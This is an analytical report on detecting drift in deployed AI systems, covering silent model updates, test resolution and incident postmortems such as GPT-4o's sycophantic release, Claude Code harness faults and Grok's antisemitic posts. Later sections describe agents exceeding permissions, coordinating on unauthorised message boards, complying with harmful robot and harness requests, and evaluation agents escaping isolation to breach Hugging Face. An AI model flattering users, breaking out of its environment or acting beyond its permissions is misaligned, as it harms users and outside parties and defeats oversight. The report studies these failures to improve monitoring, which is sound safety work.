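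A provider could make these tests less necessary by stating exactly which version it serves and which version it tested. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much of this outsiders can determine for nine developers and seven hosting companies. They scored public documents, terms of service and standard API responses on 29 questions, and tried to trace each developer's latest safety report to the model its API was serving. They did not test how the models behaved, so the study can show gaps in disclosure but not whether the models were less safe than promised.

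| What the developer does | Developers out of nine |
|---|---:|
| Uses dated or versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated, in a form customers can request | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the one it evaluated | 0 |

Anthropic is the only developer that names the version it evaluated, though its reports also include some results from other internal versions. OpenAI's customers request versions with dates in their names, but its safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" and does not identify which dated version produced them.

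A stable name can also cover a series of models. "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over 19 months. DeepSeek documented these releases, but software that used the name would have switched models automatically. Safeguards can also differ between services that host a model. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have.

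Abraham and Bucknall cite the hosting company Replicate as evidence that better disclosure is feasible. Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its contents, and keeps old versions available. Independent testing could fill some of the gap at other companies, but six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. One author did all the scoring, although the other checked the evidence.

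### Changed answers and lost ability

Even when researchers can test both versions, a lower score does not necessarily mean that the newer one can do less. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions.

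AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour but no loss of capability, although many readers had taken it as proof that the model was getting worse. The study had originally tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored perfectly. According to the article, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and all four models were equally bad at the task.

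A later version of the paper used 500 primes and 500 composites, which removes this problem. The March version scored 84% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, so it was doing more than guessing. The June version usually did not follow this instruction, and its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 for the March version. Without the instruction, the March version scored 60% and the June version 51%. Most of the decline came from the June version no longer writing out its reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether it could still have solved the problems by reasoning step by step.

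Formatting caused a similar problem in the programming test. Chen and colleagues counted code as successful only if it ran exactly as the model returned it, so extra formatting could make a working program fail. A person could easily remove the formatting, but the change would matter to a company whose software runs the code automatically, even if GPT-4 could program as well as before.

### ChatGPT-5's reversal

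One outside test of how chatbots respond to delusions and conspiracy theories found evidence of a change in safety. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), another language model played a suggestible user in 20-turn conversations. Graders then counted harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and weighted each by its strength.

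Tests in mid-August and early October 2025 used the same 14 opening prompts. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had reversed to about ten to one in favour of helpful behaviour. ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so a change in the test is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

The size of the reversal is less certain, because both ratios come from an AI grader. Two people also graded the October conversations, and their average scores for ChatGPT-5 were 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful behaviour, a ratio of only 2.6 to one.

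The change may have been deliberate. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, and this reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The timing is consistent with this update causing the reversal, but nobody has shown that it did. The API name in the test, "gpt-5-chat-latest", is meant to point to whatever version ChatGPT currently uses, so users should have expected the model behind it to change.

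Kirgis and colleagues conclude that a deployed model can differ dramatically from the one researchers tested the day before. This is possible, but the steady results for ChatGPT-4o suggest that such changes do not happen all the time. The difference they measured between the API and the ordinary chat website may be a more persistent problem for outside monitoring. ChatGPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.4 on the website, so even a perfect record of the API would not have accurately reflected what most people saw.

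Google's models have also changed considerably between announced versions. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested how often three successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade people of harmful things. The May version did so very often on extreme topics. In the June version, attempts fell by about 50 percentage points in some categories, including incitement to physical violence. The researchers believe their work contributed to the improvement.

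### How small a change a test can detect

These safety tests found large differences. When a test finds none, readers need to know how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that every such test should come with a stated resolution, as a laboratory scale does. Disposition drift is a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight.

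Kaplan first runs each test twice on the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time is then

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

One of the tests measures whether a model declines to seek more resources or influence than its task requires, using 30 questions in six wordings each. The smallest drift it could detect was about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched on. With reasoning off, or on a Llama model that does not reason before answering, it was between 6.5 and 11 points. For a test with 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these limits would take four times as many questions.

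Rare failures are much harder to measure than common ones. To distinguish a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

The same rule shows the limits of the ChatGPT-5 test. The October score for harmful behaviour, 1.95, has a standard error of 0.65. If researchers repeated the test with 14 separate conversations and similar variation, they could reliably detect only a change of about

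2.8 × √2 × 0.65 ≈ 2.6

The harmful-behaviour score could therefore double without the test reliably detecting it. Comparing conversations that start with the same prompt should help, though how much depends on how similar their scores are.

Kaplan also deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When 75% of the advice was harmful, Qwen with reasoning on gave 1.2 percentage points fewer acceptable answers about resources and influence than a version trained only on correct advice, a gap too small to distinguish from noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points for the same weights. The share of harmful answers to new medical questions rose from 2% with reasoning on to 42% with it off.

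A clean test result therefore applies only to the settings tested. An operator who switches off reasoning to save money could abruptly change how safe the model is without changing its weights. The study used two small open models and fairly extreme training data, so it does not show how often this happens with commercial updates.

### New patients, same model

A system's behavior can also change while its software stays the same. In spring 2020, many US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which looks for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression model with fixed coefficients. An outsider who kept submitting the same patient record would therefore have received the same score before and during the pandemic.

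In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in the weeks around each health system's first case of COVID-19. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Time relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
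| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. A dashboard showing only the number of alerts would have looked normal one week after the first case, even though the share of patients with an alert was already rising.

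Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The actual figure was 21%, so more patients must also have had conditions that triggered the model.

Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported getting too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. They point out that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched, and that the usual response to a sepsis alert, designed for bacterial infections, may not suit COVID-19. The study does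 not show whether patients were safer with the alerts on or off.

In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that training a medical model for one task on a limited population makes it certain to deteriorate as patients change. They do not expect general-purpose language models to decline inevitably, but they expect them to behave differently across patient groups in ways that are hard to predict. They suggest that hospitals combine error reports from all tools that rely on the same ability. For example, if three summarising tools each leave out a few important facts, the errors may look random until staff combine the reports and notice that all the errors involve long records.

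The sepsis model now has a second version, which hospitals can train on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluates this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, but the model still produced many false alarms. The researchers recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

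## Incidents caused by updates to a model or its software

Outside tests can show that a deployed system has changed, but they rarely show what the company changed or how it checked the update beforehand. Outsiders mostly depend on companies to report those details after something has gone wrong. Such reports have covered a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, two periods when Claude gave worse answers, and a day when the chatbot Grok praised Hitler.

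### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its answers were geared to please users even when this was dishonest or bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

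OpenAI builds such updates from many small adjustments. Staff test these separately, then combine them in a single model and evaluate it. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate the model's answers, and the weight of each affects what the model learns. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

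Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Say the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1.0 points below a frank one, and three new signals each score it 0.4 points higher. With one new signal, the flattering answer is still behind:

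−1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6

With all three, it is ahead:

−1.0 + 3 × 0.4 = +0.2

Training would now push the model towards flattery, even though frank answers would still have scored higher in each of three separate tests. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, and some of the changes were not reward signals, so the real mechanism may have been more complicated.

OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways before releasing it:

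| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns of a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it felt slightly off |
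| Sycophancy evaluation | – | None in the release process |

An A/B test compares users who are given the new version with users of the old one. Because people often like being agreed with, a bigger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. The safety evaluations focused mainly on users who wanted to do harm, but the people at risk from a sycophantic model were ordinary users asking for an opinion.

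The expert testers' subjective impressions were the only remaining reason to hold back the update. OpenAI chose to launch it, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI and a New York Times investigation both describe people noticing a problem that automated tests had missed, but they differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The Times investigation makes the warning sound more specific. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. A reprint in Khaleej Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them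 talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, so monitoring after release worked much faster than in some of the later cases. But The Decoder reports that the version OpenAI restored, from March, also had problems with sycophancy.

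OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery may do far more damage when a user is planning to leave a marriage than when they are sharing a poem. The gradual change in how people used ChatGPT had therefore made an abrupt change in its personality more dangerous, and the release tests had not kept up.

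### Fixing sycophancy with a prompt

OpenAI's first remedy was a new system prompt, and later research shows that such a change can strongly affect sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models with a baseline prompt and with one that told the model to prioritise accuracy. Across 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, the second prompt lowered the models' failure rates by 24 to 57 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%.

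The same prompt also made models fail in the opposite way, by withholding validation in another 110 scenarios where it was appropriate. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate in these scenarios rose from 0.9% to 25.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. The rate rose for all eight models, but the increase was statistically significant for only five. About half of the new failures were severe, while the remaining sycophancy was nearly always mild.

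After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. These results suggest that OpenAI also needs to test for excessive coldness, because an update that corrects sycophancy could pass the new evaluations and still make the chatbot worse for people in distress.

The April update does not seem to have been part of a steady rise in sycophancy that a trend line could have predicted. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies by counting how many considerations each gave for and against a user's initial leaning. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. But the test used only each model's first response, so it would miss sycophancy that builds up over a long conversation. The survey could also easily have missed a version that was live for less than a week.

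### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that it had become forgetful, careless or less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness. The model's weights did not change, and the problems did not affect customers who used Claude through the API.

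| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Prompt that limited the length of messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The reasoning effort setting controls how long Claude thinks before it acts. At high effort, it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic judged the gain in speed worth the loss in intelligence and made medium the default. A dialog box told users about the change, and most kept the new setting, but many then complained.

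Shortly before the reversal, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, was still defending medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users. The disagreement arose partly because a setting that suits most tasks can be a poor choice for people who mainly use the agent for hard ones, and those people had the most reason to complain.

The second change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after a break of more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the software cleared it again on every turn from then on. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions.

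Human and automated code reviews did not catch the bug, and neither did unit tests, which check small pieces of code, or end-to-end tests, which check the whole program. Staff used Claude Code in their own work, but often in versions built for testing new features. An internal experiment with message queuing made the bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

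The faulty requests could not reuse stored text from earlier requests, so they took more computation. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly quickly. A chart of the computation used by sessions that had been idle might have revealed the bug sooner than any test of answer quality. A single chart for all sessions would have shown the increase less clearly, because most sessions may never have had a long break.

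The final change came with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

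A drop of this size is hard to measure. If a model passes a share p of its tests, the number of independent tests needed on each version to detect a fall of d, with the 80% chance of success that Kaplan used, is roughly

n ≈ 2p(1 − p) · (2.8/d)²

If a model passes 80% of its tests, reliably detecting a fall of 3 percentage points takes about 2,800 tests per version. A suite of 500 tests could reliably detect only a fall of about 7 points or more. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but the suite must also contain tasks that the change affects. Anthropic does not give the size of its suites or say whether the 3% was in percentage points.

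### Why three faults looked like noise

The timing of the three changes made the complaints hard to interpret. For the first 22 days, only the lower effort setting was in force. For the next 12, the bug was active as well. The bug then continued alone for three days. After six days with none of the three problems, the length limit was in force for four days. A user who compared Claude Code from one week to the next could truthfully report that it had become worse, improved and become worse again.

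The changes also affected different users. The first did not affect those who switched back to high effort, and the second affected only those who left a session idle for an hour. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in user feedback, and its own use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

An overall count of complaints is poorly suited to this because it combines several effects that start and stop at different times. Splitting the complaints by version, effort setting and idle time would have helped, since the bug could only affect sessions on one side of the one-hour idle threshold. But an operator would have to suspect that idle time mattered before splitting the data that way.

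Users also collected their own evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to start editing before it had researched the problem, and that it reasoned less deeply. The second finding is less secure than evidence from records of tool calls. In a reply to a similar analysis, Cherny pointed out that a display change had removed raw reasoning from the files stored on users' computers, so an analyst might mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

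Other outside figures deserve more caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The figures for two earlier Claude models were 51% and 50%, so the tests provide little evidence of a sudden decline. They also compare models, whereas the faults were in the harness. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47% fall in code quality, compared with Anthropic's 3%. The two numbers need not conflict, because Anthropic's covers only the effect of the length limit, while Kennedy's team combined defects, security issues and completed tasks.

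### From lower quality to lower safety

Anthropic reports that Claude Code became worse at programming, but not that Claude became more willing to help with attacks or to act against its users. The case matters for safety because the same release process also has to catch dangerous changes. If an experiment in an internal build hides a fault, a safety test run on that build will pass for the same reason that Anthropic's checks passed.

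A fault like this could also affect safety directly. An agent may work out early in a task that it must not touch a certain database, then lose that reasoning after a break. A monitor that reads the stored conversation would lose the same text. Anthropic reported neither problem, but an operator who sees caching only as a way to save time and money would have little reason to test for them.

The biggest difference is that users are more likely to report a loss of quality than a loss of safety. Programmers notice when an agent breaks their code, and Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users allowed it to find the faults. A person who wants help with a cyberattack will not report that the model refuses less often, and most people will not complain that a chatbot agrees with them too much. User feedback at least prompted the search that found a 3% loss of coding quality,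 but an equal loss of safety could have continued much longer.

### Claude's infrastructure faults in 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before, with different causes. Its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when a fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to all platforms two weeks later.

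The second fault, which began on 25 August, made the model occasionally choose words that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the fault lasted only 56.5 hours, according to a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

The third fault traces back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on irrelevant details such as whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could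 succeed once and fail the next time.

Before such changes, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and tried new software on a small "canary" group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still complete a test after choosing a wrong word. Privacy rules that protect customers also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so engineers could not simply look up the bad answers.

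The routing fault shows how much depends on how an operator groups its data. Say that Claude normally answers 80% of a set of test questions correctly, and that a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. When 0.8% of requests go astray, the overall score falls by

0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points

By the formula above, the operator would need about 980,000 questions before the change and another 980,000 after it to detect this reliably. In the worst hour, when the overall score would have fallen by 3.2 points, about 2,500 questions before and 2,500 after would have been enough. But if the operator tested each group of servers separately, it could detect the 20-point gap with fewer than 100 questions per group.

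The fault also affected people unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually went there too, so a few users got repeated bad answers while most noticed nothing. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message.

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's seemingly routine server change. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. It has since added a test for unexpected characters and promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems customers use. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) thought the company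 relied too much on evaluations and should have had more ordinary software tests. This criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because a direct check of whether the shortcut returned the right words would not have depended on Claude making enough mistakes to fail a benchmark.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and its account on the social network X answers users in public. On 8 July 2025, the account posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that the account also gave instructions for breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a lawyer in Minnesota, and assaulting him.

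In a statement four days later, xAI blamed an update to software that prepares posts for the model. The update had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and mistakenly added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. The language model itself had not changed. Staff noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July but did not switch off the account's replies until about 3:13 p.m., more than three hours later and a little over 16 hours after the update.

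To find the cause, xAI removed instructions one at a time, much as Anthropic later did with Claude Code's prompt. It identified three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of a post, and to reply like a human. In a hateful thread, these instructions led the model to continue the hate. xAI did not count another of the old lines, which called Grok extremely skeptical, among the causes. That line had also appeared in a prompt that xAI published in May.

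xAI tests a new language model by itself and then again once it is connected to Grok's account, including with attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It does not say whether the update of 7 July went through these tests. After release, technical staff watch the account, and xAI also relies on feedback from users. On 9 July, the company said it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to CBS News. This suggests that any earlier filter was either absent or inadequate. Such a filter would not have needed to know that the prompt had changed, only that a post praised Hitler.

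The old instructions may not have been the whole cause. Saeedy found that xAI had rewritten Grok's public prompt by 6 July, the day before the faulty update. The new version included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them well. xAI removed this instruction on the evening of 8 July, but in its statement it attributed the behaviour only to the old instructions. Both changes were to the harness, so the conclusion about monitoring is the same either way. But if the new instruction contributed, the behaviour resulted from a deliberate decision as well as an accident.

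Outsiders could see that line only because of an earlier incident. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* dates to about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts, which helped reporters in July, but a published prompt is of limited use if other software can add instructions to it.

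### What companies choose to publish

These reports are useful because companies know things that outsiders cannot measure, such as which line of code they changed and which tests they ran. But the reports are voluntary. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it does not "typically share this level of technical detail" about its infrastructure. In all of these cases, users could see that something was wrong, and many complained in public. A company has much less reason to explain a fault that nobody outside has noticed.

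A company that catches a bad update before release usually publishes no report, for example when a canary group reveals a problem and engineers withdraw the update within an hour. The reported incidents therefore cannot be used to estimate how often release tests fail. That would require the total number of updates, and the closest available figure is OpenAI's remark that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If one of those five went badly wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%.

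Outsiders can check some of the companies' explanations better than others. Anthropic published a short program that reproduces the 2025 compiler bug, so other engineers can test that part of its account. The New York Times interviews and the public record of Grok's prompts provide partial checks on OpenAI's and xAI's accounts, respectively, and both complicate the company's version. Nobody outside OpenAI can test whether the thumbs-up reward was the deciding factor, because that would require retraining the model without it.

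The reports are strong evidence that release tests and user metrics can miss large changes in behaviour. They don't show whether the companies' classifiers and probes missed them too, because none gives a runtime monitor's catch rate before and after the change. After repairing Grok, xAI replayed the posts that had triggered the unacceptable answers to confirm that the new answers were acceptable. Similarly, running a stored set of attacks through the faulty and repaired versions would have shown whether the safeguards had weakened while the fault was live.

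## Incidents after models gained new tools or settings

When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, a person still has to act on it, but an agent with a command line and internet access can take the harmful step itself. A test that only grades answers does not measure whether the agent will take that step. New tools or a new setting can therefore make old test results irrelevant even if the model's weights and users stay the same.

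### Actions that earlier tests never sampled

A chatbot test samples one answer or a few turns of conversation. An agent produces a sequence of actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones, so even a large test covers a tiny share of the possible sequences. Internet access adds websites, accounts and people that the developer did not choose and cannot reset after a test. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the potential harm grows with the agent's access and the stakes of its task.

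Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its permissions with each action, it will do so in 0.1% of ten-action tasks but in 18% of 2,000-action tasks. The chance per action may also rise, because a stuck agent tries things it would otherwise have no reason to try.

OpenAI found signs of this in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer also used the board more often.

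Testing agents separately assumes that their results are independent, which is no longer true once they can communicate. Suppose an agent working alone has a 0.1% chance of finding a way around a restriction. Among 2,000 agents with no contact, about two will find one. If the 2,000 share a message board, there is an 86% chance that at least one will find a way, and then all the others can use it. A developer who tested the agents separately would measure the 0.1% correctly but badly underestimate the risk.

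### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Several experiments from October 2026 compared how models handle harmful requests with and without tools. The largest drop in refusals across a whole group of models was in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026). The models refused 73% of dangerous requests in ordinary text and 84% when the text presented the task as one for a robot. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they refused only 18% to 25%, depending on the method of control.

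The robot version of the text listed the same objects, so missing information does not explain the fall in refusals. The models refused a request involving a brick in 68 of 70 text samples, while one type of robot agent never refused it. Tests on a physical robot gave similar results. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all the text requests and GPT-6 Sol refused 76%, but neither refused in any of their 201 trials with the robot.

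Chat tests can also make an agent look less cautious than it is. The robot agents refused a request involving a doll in 18 of 35 trials with one control method, although both Claude models in the study had complied every time a user made the same request in text.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) looked for an internal cause in five models, using 2,304 prompts. In the worst case, a model still made tool calls for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model chose an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. A probe that relied on this signal could therefore lose accuracy as soon as the model received tools.

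However, restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly by removing the call instead of making it safe. Something else about the tool setting must also contribute.

Other comparisons found much smaller effects. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. Every model had a higher rate of failing to refuse with tools than without them, on all three sets of harmful requests, but the average increase was only 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%.

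The harness can matter more than the presence of tools. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested general models in existing harnesses for scientific work. One test used PAIR, an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get a model to comply. PAIR succeeded in 2% of cases against GPT-5.5 alone and in 60% when the model ran in either of two harnesses, ChemToolAgent and CACTUS. Each figure comes from one run on 50 requests, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

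| Setting | Measure | Without tools or harness | With tools or harness |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Controlling a simulated robot | Requests refused | 73–84% | 18–25% |
| Images, open-weight models | Failures to refuse | 40.7% | 47.7% |
| Images, commercial models | Failures to refuse | 22.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.5 in ChemToolAgent, PAIR | Successful attacks | 2% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Luna in DrugAgent, direct requests | Successful attacks | 2.7% | 1.3% |

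The last row shows that refusal rates alone can be a misleading measure of safety. GPT-6 Luna's refusals fell from 46.0% to 8.7% inside DrugAgent, yet slightly fewer attacks succeeded. A model can fail to help without explicitly refusing. An operator who monitored only refusals would have seen an apparent collapse in safety that the attack results did not confirm.

A model can become less safe even as it becomes less capable. DrugAgent lowered one model's accuracy on advanced science questions by 34 points and raised the success rate of attacks by 70 points.

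These results vary too much for a developer to account for tools by subtracting a standard amount from a chat score. The evidence that chat tests can be misleading is strong, but each combination of model, tools and harness needs its own test.

### Safeguards missing from an OpenAI evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation left their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were trying to complete ExploitGym tasks, and many were looking for the answers to them.

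OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the most its models could do, so it deliberately left out safeguards that its customers' versions had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe what these safeguards would have done:

| Safeguard | Where OpenAI normally used it | Result in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity work | Customer products | Would have flagged high-risk answers in the evaluation |
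| Production system prompt and harness | Customer products | Could cut the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to under 1% of its earlier level |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls | Codex, its coding agent | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Monitors that read the chain of thought | Many training runs and most internal coding | Would have paged staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face |

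The classifiers would have been of limited use here. ExploitGym requires models to attack software, so a hacking classifier would probably flag permitted work as well as the intrusion. Blocking the flagged work would also have ruined the measurement. A monitor that only alerts staff would not interfere with the measurement. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors of this kind, but it had concentrated them on internal coding and did not run them on these evaluations.

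The breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation came on 19 July. If the retrospective finding is right, the chain-of-thought monitor would have paged staff at least nine days before that alert. The alert concerned suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems. The company had no evidence until 20 July linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, which Hugging Face had publicly disclosed on 16 July.

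### Warnings from May to July

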